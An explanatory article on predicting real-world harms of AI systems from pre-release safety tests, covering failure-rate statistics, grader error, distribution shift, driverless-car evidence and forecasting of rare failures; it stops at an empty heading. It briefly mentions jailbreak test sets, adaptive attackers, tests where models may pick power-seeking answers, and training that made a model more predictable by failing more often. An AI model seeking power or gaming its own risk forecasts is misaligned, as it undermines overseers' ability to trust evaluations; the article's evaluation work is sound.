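# Predicting the harms of deployed AI systems from tests made before release

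## From a test score to harm in use: the steps of the inference

Pre-release safety testing means measuring, before the public can use an AI system, how often it behaves harmfully. A test for a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, usually consists of a set of prompts and a rule for scoring the replies. The developer runs the model on every prompt, and a person or another model labels each reply as acceptable or as a failure, such as an insult, instructions for a weapon or a dangerous drug dose. Researchers publish many such test sets as benchmarks, which anyone can use to score a model. Companies publish their own results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), regulators have begun to treat these results as their main evidence for oversight decisions.

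A test score matters because of what people infer from it. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that evaluation is essentially prediction. Anyone who calls a system fit for purpose is predicting that it will behave acceptably in future cases, much as universities use admission tests to predict success in a degree. For AI systems, these predictions are often poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour in the real world. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. Writing out the steps of the inference helps show where such a gap can open.

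### What the test measures and what it should predict

Start with a single prompt, x. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may bring a harmless reply nine times and a harmful one the tenth. The elicitation probability, p(x), is the chance that x produces the harmful behaviour on one try. Now let D be a distribution of inputs, meaning all the prompts a system might receive together with the share of the total that each makes up. The true failure rate under D is the average of p(x) over that mix:

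R(D) = the sum, over all prompts x, of D(x) × p(x)

Nobody observes R(D) directly. What the developer has is a test average, r = k / n, where k is the number of replies that the grader labelled as failures and n is the number of test prompts. Those prompts come from the evaluation distribution, Q, so r is an estimate of R(Q). The released system faces the deployment distribution, which may change daily; write D_t for the mix on day t. If people use the system N_t times on day t, and the average failure does an amount of damage s (its severity, in money, injuries or some other unit), the harm over T days is

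H = N_1 × R(D_1) × s + N_2 × R(D_2) × s + … + N_T × R(D_T) × s

When some kinds of failure are much worse than others, the same sum must be computed separately for each kind. Predicting harm from a test means using the single number r in place of every R(D_t).

Suppose a developer tests an assistant on 9,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 medical questions. It fails on 9 of the ordinary requests (0.1%) and 20 of the medical questions (2%), so its overall failure rate is 29 in 10,000, or 0.29%. If the assistant then handles 10 million turns a day (a turn is one message and its reply), the expected number of failures is 29,000 a day, provided nothing changes. Medical questions would cause 20,000 of them, despite making up only a tenth of the traffic. The 0.29% rate therefore depends on both the model and the nine-to-one mix of prompts. If the developer had used 5,000 prompts of each kind, the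 same model would have failed on about 1.05% of them. Burden argues more generally that a success rate means little unless the reader knows how hard the test items were.

### Five conditions

For the test average to predict H, five things have to be true:

- The test has enough prompts that luck in drawing them, or in the model's replies, cannot move r far from R(Q).
- The grader labels every harmful reply as a failure, and no harmless ones.
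- Users send the system the same mix of inputs as the test contains, so that D_t matches Q on every day of the period.
- The model treats a given input in use just as it treated that input in the test.
- Harms simply add up, so that a hundred failures do a hundred times the damage of one, whoever suffers them and in whatever order they come.

Kaur gives a shorter list: enough data, test inputs that represent real ones, and robustness beyond the specific prompts in the test. Grading has no separate entry because Kaur defines the harm rate relative to a scoring rule, so a stricter grader simply produces a different rate. Anyone who wants to predict damage still has to check whether the rule picks out the damaging replies. In the running example, a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a thousand would produce about ten of the 29 failures.

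Graders sometimes mark permitted replies as unacceptable. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the share of acceptable replies on hate-related prompts fell from 94.3% for the previous model to 86.8%. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate disallowed content, and its policies permit such translations. In other cases, people don't agree on the right grade. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. One, who had built a mental-health benchmark, reported that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm.

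Even a perfect grader would assess only the system's replies. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, distinguish a system's first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate or toxic, from its second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using it. Benchmarks measure first-order effects. A wrong dose causes harm only if somebody takes it, which depends on the user, the pharmacist and the setting. The formula combines all of these into s. The adding-up condition can also fail, for instance when one accident ends everything that would have followed. An average over many users at one moment may then be a bad guide to what happens to one of them over time.

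### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the evaluation and deployment distributions. Kaur measured one such shift by comparing two public benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a collection of chatbot conversations. On a word-based measure of similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries. A neural measure gave 0.19 and 0.055. Some difference is expected, because the benchmarks contain harmful requests and the real queries are ordinary traffic. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so no one has measured how well these benchmarks resemble actual misuse.

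Without some assumption relating the two distributions, even a test that finds no failures puts no upper bound on the failure rate in use. Kaur supposes that all the failures lie among inputs that the test almost never samples but users almost always submit. The test will then very probably find no failures, and the system will fail nearly every time it is used. Real systems are not this extreme, but the example shows that any bound depends on an assumption about how Q and D_t are related, and that assumption needs defending.

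Covariate shift is the milder case, in which the mix of inputs changes but the chance of failure on each input stays the same. Suppose a flu season doubles the medical share of the assistant's traffic, from 10% to 20%, with questions of the same sort as before. The assistant answers each question as well as it did in the test, but its overall failure rate rises from 0.29% to 0.48%, or 48,000 failures a day. The name comes from statistics, where input features are called covariates, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains.

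Concept shift is a change in the chance of failure on the same input, or in the standard for what counts as a failure. Li and colleagues take the example of hate speech from earlier research. Its forms, its targets and the meanings that particular communities attach to words all change, so a fixed set of labelled examples slowly stops matching what people find hateful. Concept shift can happen while the mix of inputs stays the same, so a developer can't rule it out by finding that current traffic matches the test set.

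### Tests that aim to provoke failure

Many safety tests break the matching-inputs condition on purpose. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) separates two goals of testing before release. One is to see how a model copes under stress, in situations that will hardly ever arise in real traffic, and the other is to find out which kinds of misbehaviour will occur in use, and how often. Designers of stress tests choose prompts they expect to cause trouble, whereas estimating rates of misbehaviour requires prompts in the proportions in which users send them.

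The GPT-5.5 card reports both a test score and an estimated rate in use for harassment. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, 82.2% of the model's replies were acceptable, a failure rate of 17.8%. OpenAI also used deployment simulation, which regenerates replies in past conversations with the unreleased model. It estimated that, in traffic like the previous model's, graders would flag about 0.056% of turns as potential violations of the same policy. The two rates differ by a factor of about 300. For an assistant with 10 million turns a day, the first would mean 1.78 million harassing replies daily and the second 5,600. Only the smaller figure is meant to estimate a rate in use, and it is far from exact. OpenAI calls the method experimental, reports sometimes significant biases in it, and expects lower rates in practice because the estimate leaves out the other safeguards around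 the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning that error rates on its difficult prompts do not represent average traffic. A stress test can still show that a failure is possible, which gives developers something concrete to repair. It can also separate models that an easier test no longer tells apart. On the harassment prompts, the share of acceptable replies went from 70.6% for GPT-5.1 to 81.0%, 79.0% and then 82.2% for its successors. Stress tests are also relevant to deliberate attackers, who do not pick their prompts at random from everyday traffic. For Astra, OpenAI reported how often the model resisted an adaptive attacker as the number of permitted attempts grew, which an average over ordinary conversations would not show.

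A test set that collects one model's failures tends to make the next model look better by comparison, whether or not it has improved in other ways. Astra refused more of a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training) than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 did, but OpenAI notes that the older models' lower scores were to be expected, since the prompts came from programs designed to defeat earlier models.

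### How far current benchmarks connect to risk

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), the fullest survey of the field, reviews 210 safety benchmarks from machine-learning, language-processing and fairness research. Most of them cover only a small part of the formula for H. About 81% test only for known risks defined in advance, and just two are designed to find failures that nobody foresaw. For 79%, the main or only result is a pass-or-fail proportion. About 68% consist of single exchanges, although people hold longer conversations with deployed systems. Only 36 distinguish more severe harms from less severe ones, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

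Yu and colleagues then try to supply the missing terms. Their first step is to multiply a model's failure rate in a category by the share of real queries that fall into it. They take the failure rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and the shares from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries. For Claude 3 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in 2024, the results are these:

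| Category | Refusal rate on the benchmark | Share of real queries | Implied harmful replies per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The last two refusal rates are similar, but the implied exposures differ by a factor of ten, and those in the first and last rows differ by a factor of about a thousand. The multiplication assumes that the model refuses real queries in a category as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts, most of which a language model wrote. Yu and colleagues also warn that WildChat is a biased sample of users. They present the result as a demonstration that prevalence matters and do not claim that it is precise.

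Their second step adds severity, using copyright as the test case. They start from a failure rate of roughly 1 in 100 on copyright prompts under jailbreak, and assume that 1 query in 100 is a jailbreak and that 1 infringement in 1,000 ends in a lawsuit. A platform with 1,000 daily users produces about 3.65 million queries a year, and a typical court award is about $32,000. Multiplying these figures and rounding to powers of ten gives expected court awards of about $10,000 a year.

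The award is the weakest part of the calculation. The $32,000 figure is the midpoint of past awards on a logarithmic scale, but calculating H requires their ordinary average, which a few enormous awards pull upwards. If awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, their average is more than ten times the midpoint, and the expected liability is nearer $100,000. Yu and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration of structure, and it works as one because a reader can see which factor to dispute. They also record a deeper objection from Dobbe (2022), that this style of risk assessment may not suit AI at all, because failures arise more from interactions among people, institutions and software than from a component that breaks with a fixed probability. On that view, multiplying better estimates of each factor would still not give a reliable result.

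People who build these benchmarks seem to share some of the doubt. None of the industry participants Li and colleagues interviewed used published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. They relied on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave), user logs and user feedback. The study had only five interviewees, whom the researchers found through their own contacts and social media, so its findings cannot be generalized to the industry. One of the five, who had more than ten years of experience in evaluation, said it is generally unclear what a good or bad score on a safety benchmark means, beyond letting a company call its product okay.

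## What a test can show when nothing changes after release

Suppose neither the inputs nor the model's behaviour changes after release, so that every R(D_t) equals R(Q). The developer can still misestimate R(Q) by running too few prompts, running prompts that are too similar, or trusting a grader that makes mistakes.

### When the test finds no failures

Take a failure much worse than the 29 in the running example, such as advice that leads a user to a fatal overdose, and suppose that none of the 10,000 test replies contained one. If the true rate of this failure is R, each reply avoids it with probability 1 − R. For n independent prompts the chance of a clean test is therefore (1 − R)^n. The developer can ask which rate would leave only a 5% chance of a clean test:

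(1 − R)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − R) ≈ −3, and for small R, ln(1 − R) is almost exactly −R. So R ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 10,000 prompts, the upper bound is 0.03%. At 10 million turns a day, the assistant could give the fatal advice up to 3,000 times a day, even though the developer has never seen it do so.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.03%, fewer than one in twenty such tests would give a clean result. It is not the probability that the rate is below 0.03%, which also depends on how plausible different rates were before the test. The 3,000 a day is not a best guess either, since the true number could be zero.

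Kaur calculated how often a model with a given failure rate would pass tests of various sizes without a single failure:

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

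AdvBench has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. If a failure occurs once in a hundred replies, a test needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of missing it below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have that many. If it occurs once in a thousand replies, the test needs 2,995 prompts, which is more than any of the eight has.

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change the odds that a model fails at a given rate rather than at half that rate. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean run on 520 prompts cuts the odds on the higher rate to about a fourteenth. For 0.1% and 0.05%, it cuts them only to about 77%. Even a clean run on 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for failures this rare, the field should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

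One alternative is to use a skilled attacker. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would then be about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts are when the question is whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. These figures are illustrative. Using the method in practice requires knowing both success rates, which means trying the campaign on a model already known to be unsafe. A campaign counts as one trial even if the attacker sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the earlier replies.

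### When the test finds some

The developer in the running example saw 29 ordinary failures. When failures are rare, their number varies from one test to the next by roughly its square root, here about 5.4. Adding and subtracting twice that gives a rough 95% interval of 18 to 40. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is 19 to 42, so the failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.19% to 0.42%, or 19,000 to 42,000 failures a day after release. The interval for ordinary requests alone, with 9 failures in 9,000, is wider relative to the rate, from about 0.05% to 0.19%. Estimating the overall rate to within 20% would take around 96 observed failures, or some 33,000 prompts at the current rate.

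Test suites can miss real differences between models, especially when failures are rare. Kaur simulated running the eight suites on a model that fails on 1% of prompts and on a successor that fails half as often. The chance of detecting this difference, called statistical power, ranged from 14.9% for the smallest suite to 59.3% for the largest. It was 22.6% for AdvBench, so a developer using that suite would miss the improvement more than three times in four. Reaching the customary 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts for each model. At a failure rate of 8%, half of the suites have adequate power.

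These percentages depend on failure rates that Kaur assumed, and the only property of each suite that affects them is its size. The smallest suite, XSTest, measures whether models refuse harmless requests, so its power to detect harm is somewhat hypothetical.

### Prompts that fail together

All of this arithmetic assumes independent prompts. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one member of such a family well will probably handle the others well too. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which depends on the average family size m and on ρ, a correlation that is 0 when prompts in a family fail independently and 1 when they always pass or fail together:

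design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample = n / design effect

With families of 25 prompts and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 10,000 prompts are equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones, and the bound on the unseen failure rises from 3,000 a day to roughly 10,000. This is an approximation, and when a test finds no failures, Kaur recommends a model that lets the failure rate differ between families. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier results in which even small departures from independence had a large effect on cautious estimates of software reliability.

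Drawing several replies to the same prompt raises a similar problem. Kaur gives the example of the document Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can go wrong. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many were harmful, so readers cannot work out the share of harmful replies, which is the rate that matters to users. Across nine such disclosures, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials, and none with the information needed to correct for correlation.

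### When the grader makes mistakes

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of good replies. In a test of 100,000 prompts, there will be about one real failure and about 100 false ones. The developer would report a rate a hundred times too high.

Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of good replies that it passes. The share of replies that it flags, r, has a part from each kind:

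r = Se × R + (1 − Sp) × (1 − R)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

R = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the running example, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, the measured rate of 0.29% would be corrected to 0.21%, or 21,000 failures a day.

The correction is unreliable when real failures are much rarer than false flags. With 100 false flags expected, the count will vary by chance between about 80 and 120, so subtracting 100 leaves anything from −20 to 20 when the right answer is one. A small error in the grader's measured specificity also distorts the estimate. If the true specificity is 99.89% instead of 99.9%, the grader produces ten extra false flags, and the developer would estimate about a dozen failures instead of one. By the rule of three, ruling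 out a false-flag rate above 1 in 100,000 would take some 300,000 replies that people had confirmed as good, with the grader flagging none of them. The formula also assumes that the grader is as accurate on the test as it was on the examples used to measure it, and it fails when Se + Sp = 1, because such a grader flags good and bad replies equally often.

When the grader flags only a hundred replies, people can read them all and remove the false alarms, but they won't see the real failures that the grader passed. If the grader misses half of the real failures, a run of 10,000 prompts with no confirmed failures gives only as much evidence as 5,000 prompts checked by a grader that misses none, and the upper bound on the fatal advice doubles to 6,000 a day.

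### Very low failure rates

Software engineers ran into these limits decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, started from a common requirement for airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They asked what a tester can conclude after t0 hours without any failure. If the tester begins with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally plausible, the chance of surviving a further t hours is

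t0 / (t0 + t)

So after 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000 clean hours. An even chance of a billion clean hours requires a billion clean hours of testing. Similarly, if the assistant gets through 10,000 test prompts without giving the fatal advice, it has an even chance of getting through the next 10,000 turns without giving it. At 10 million turns a day, the assistant handles 10,000 turns in about 86 seconds.

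Littlewood and Strigini accept that complete ignorance is an unrealistic starting point, so they also consider a tester who has prior beliefs about a program's reliability. The tester runs the program for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. In their example, the tester must have put that chance at 46% before the test, so almost all of the final confidence comes from the prior belief.

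Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for over a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't solve this problem, because the most frequent faults show up first and each later repair removes less risk. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini consider it a serious gap that the usual models of software improvement leave this out.

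Butler and Finelli do allow an exception. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can check an input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. How much a test can show therefore depends on how many uses each test prompt represents. Language models are quick to test, but people also use them on a huge scale. To be 95% confident that the assistant gives fatal advice less than once a day on average, its developer would need 30 million test prompts, or three days' worth of traffic, answered without fatal advice and all graded correctly. In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. They wrote that confidence is then often limited by whether one can trust the test oracle, the procedure that decides if each output is right. For a language model, the oracle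 is the grader.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-documented case, because regulators and companies count both the failures and the miles. In their 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same calculation as the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with 80% power, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers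 could not establish safety by test-driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

Reliability researchers replied that nobody starts from ignorance. A company that has run simulations and checked its emergency systems has some reason to trust its cars before they reach a public road. Bayesian inference, the usual statistical way to include such evidence, requires a full prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could defend one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a more cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the cars meet an engineering target ε. The method then uses the prior distribution that fits this statement and gives the lowest final confidence.

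They prove that this worst case puts all its weight on just two failure rates. When the test finds no failures, these are the target ε and the highest acceptable rate p, and the result simplifies to

odds that the rate is acceptable = θ / (1 − θ) × e^(n × (p − ε))

where θ is the confidence before the road test and n is the number of miles. Take p to be the human death rate and ε a hundredth of it. Starting from 90% confidence, the cars need about 69 million clean miles to reach 95%. From 50% they need 273 million, almost the same as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, and from 10% they need 476 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that high prior confidence could bring the mileage down to a feasible level. Correlation pushes the other way: in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), which drops the assumption that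 successive miles are independent, runs of consecutive failures raise the mileage needed.

The hard part is then justifying the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, someone with no other information should assign a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) to its next success. Reaching 90% this way takes eight earlier systems that all met the target and were similar enough to the new one. Zhao and colleagues were more hopeful about simple safety devices, such as a monitor that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional means even when the driving software relies on machine learning.

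Meanwhile the miles have accumulated. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in five American metropolitan areas. Its published crash rates per million miles, next to those of human drivers in the same places, are these:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
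| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death, but it had about three. The upper end of a 95% interval around three events is about nine, or 0.03 per million miles, which is less than a sixth of the human rate. A difference this large can be detected with few events, whereas Kalra and Paddock estimated that it would take 11 billion miles to detect a 20% improvement in deaths alone.

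The evidence on deaths is much thinner. The headline comparison counts them together with serious injuries. Drivers at the 2013 national average would have caused only about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even 271 million miles without a death would fall just short of the 275 million needed to show a death rate as low as that average.

The comparison applies only to the roads where Waymo drives. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. None of its current cities gets much snow, and the human rate of serious crashes is four times higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix. The record also mixes successive versions of the software, which is why Zhao and colleagues treat a constant failure rate as only a first approximation.

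Kalra and Paddock's conclusion concerned evidence available before release, so Waymo's mileage doesn't refute it. To decide whether a new version is ready, Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument that draws on many kinds of test. It later checks that decision against the crash record.

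## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the test

The assistant in the running example answered 10,000 test prompts without giving the fatal advice, yet by the rule of three it could still give it up to 3,000 times a day. The test records only whether each reply was harmful, so a prompt that elicits the advice once in 50 tries will usually look as safe as one that elicits it once in a billion. A developer who knew each prompt's elicitation probability, p(x), could see how close the model came to failing and use the near misses to estimate failures that the test never produced. This might narrow the range of between 0 and 3,000 a day.

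### Sending the same prompt many times

The most direct way to measure p(x) is to send x repeatedly and count the failures, a practice that some researchers call accelerated prompt stress testing. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this with 313 harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT, without any jailbreaks. They put each request to five open models that had received safety training. First they took the single reply that each model built from its most likely words, and then 10,000 replies with the usual randomness. These are the shares of requests that drew at least one harmful reply:

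| Model | One most likely reply | 10,000 random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this rise could come from errors by the grader, which was itself a model. With 10,000 replies per request, a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for about 63% of requests, even if every reply were harmless. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the grader made fewer such errors, at least on that model's replies.

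Repeating a prompt is a poor way to estimate the overall failure rate R(Q), because replies to the same prompt tend to pass or fail together. It is more useful for estimating what happens when thousands of users ask the same thing or an attacker keeps trying. If p(x) is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure reaches 63% after 1,000 tries.

### Three measures of risk at scale

Suppose users send n prompts, x_1 to x_n. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define three quantities from the elicitation probabilities of those prompts:

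- worst-query risk = the largest of p(x_1), …, p(x_n)
- behaviour frequency = the share of all prompts with p(x) > τ, where τ is a threshold such as 50%
- aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p(x_1)) × (1 − p(x_2)) × … × (1 − p(x_n))

Worst-query risk is the probability that the most effective prompt elicits the behaviour, and behaviour frequency is how many prompts routinely elicit it. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n replies shows the behaviour. It can be high even when the other two are low. If each of 10 million prompts had a 1 in 10 million chance of eliciting the behaviour, no prompt would be dangerous by itself, but the aggregate risk would be 63%.

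The formula for H needs another quantity, the expected number of failures, which is the sum p(x_1) + … + p(x_n). Aggregate risk matters most when a single failure would be a catastrophe.

### Extrapolating from the ten worst prompts

Jones and colleagues forecast all three measures from the upper tail of the elicitation probabilities. Let Q_p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. A test with 1,000 prompts gives a rough value for Q_p(1,000), but Q_p(100,000) lies beyond its reach. Their Gumbel-tail method extends the trend in five steps:

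1. Measure p for each of the m test prompts and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
2. Keep the ten highest scores. For the i-th highest, estimate the share of all prompts that would score above it, usually as i / (m + 1). Call this share S.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten points by least squares: ln S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores.
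4. Let Q be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. There S = 1/n, so ln(1/n) = aQ + b, which gives Q = −(ln n + b) / a.
5. Convert the score back to a probability: Q_p(n) = exp(−exp(−Q)).

The published version of step 4 has a minus sign in front of b, apparently a misprint.

Suppose the fitted line gives a probability of 0.0001 for the worst prompt in 100 and 0.001 for the worst in 1,000. The corresponding scores are −2.22 and −1.93, so a is about −8.0 and b about −22.4. For n = 100,000, Q is −1.36 and the forecast is about 2%. The misprinted formula would give 99%.

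A shortcut gives the same answer. Steps 4 and 5 together make −ln Q_p(n) proportional to n^(1/a), so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q_p(n) by the same factor. In the example, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. Two more drops of a quarter take it to 5.18 and then 3.89, and e^(−3.89) is about 0.02.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For a wide class of distributions, the distribution of the largest of many draws approaches the Gumbel distribution, and ln S is then nearly linear at high scores. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores belong to this class. They support the assumption with an analogy to the smooth improvement of language models during training, then check it by experiment.

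A worst-query risk of 2% can accompany a much larger aggregate risk, so an accurate forecast for the worst prompt doesn't determine how many failures to expect. If the line in the example held for the whole worst 1% of prompts, those prompts alone would produce an average of about 0.55 failures per 100,000 uses, which gives a 42% chance of at least one. Over 10 million turns they would produce about 55 failures, of which only three or four would come from prompts rarer than one in 100,000. The other 99% of prompts, each with a failure probability below 0.0001, could add anywhere from none to nearly 1,000 more.

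### How well the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues tested the method on attempts to get harmful information about 19 dangerous substances from Anthropic's models. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance and split them into small evaluation sets and much larger simulated deployments. To reduce computation, they mostly defined the behaviour as producing one particular sentence, because they could calculate its probability exactly without sampling. Their baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores, whereas the method fits a line to the ten highest.

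When the method forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of its forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the settings tested, with evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. Since 72% of the method's forecasts missed by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

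The advantage was larger for behaviour frequency, with an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with more than 3 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues also gave a model multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different sets of instructions. Each question had a misaligned answer, such as one that involved seeking power. Estimates of the highest probability that the model would choose that answer had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

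All these forecasts assume that the evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say that they did not study distribution shift, and that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Their simulated deployments were also at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation sets, whereas one day of the assistant's traffic is about 10,000 times larger than a test of 1,000 prompts.

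### When the tail is not a straight line

Anthropic's plain-language account of the method, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, compares it to predicting the temperature of a lake's deep water from measurements at several shallow depths. But many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and prompts can behave in the same way. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real WildChat prompts labeled "toxic", using the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

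Jones and colleagues trace the errors to three causes. The first is chance, since the ten highest scores differ from one test set to another. With ten points and the usual estimate of S, chance pushes the forecast upwards on average, which may help explain why they saw more overestimates than underestimates. The second is curvature. If high scores are more common than a straight line implies, the forecast comes out too low. The third is a kind of prompt so rare that the test misses it entirely. In one of their experiments, the most dangerous kind made up 0.32% of prompts. A test set of 44 would miss it about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 would include it about 94% of the time. When the test misses it, the ten highest scores contain no information about it, so drawing the line differently can't correct the forecast.

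Schwarzer and Niekum respond by training the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment, make the forecast from the small set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error on the large one. The danger is that a model can also become more predictable by failing more often. When they trained with a single fixed split and no safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore ignores any adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk score.

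The method was tested on a language model that had to keep a password secret. Training with it cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while training that only reduced the risk cut the error by a factor of less than 6. In a second task, where an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, the method cut the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training to perform the task better.

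The password result is of limited use because the highest probability of a leak also fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, and nobody needs an accurate forecast of a probability that low. A version designed to change the model as little as possible is a better test of the idea. It cut the error by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets.

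Schwarzer and Niekum also tested a shift in prompts. They drew the evaluation sets only from the mildest family of password requests and the deployment sets from the other families. Before training, the shift raised the squared error from 3.08 to 13.83. Training with the same mismatch then reduced the error by a factor of 58.7, almost as much as the 60.6 without a shift. But the training used samples from the shifted deployment distribution, so the result applies to changes that a developer can already sample. They also prove that even when two distributions are very close by standard measures, their worst cases can differ by an arbitrarily large amount if the deployment is large enough.

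### Sampling from a model made worse on purpose

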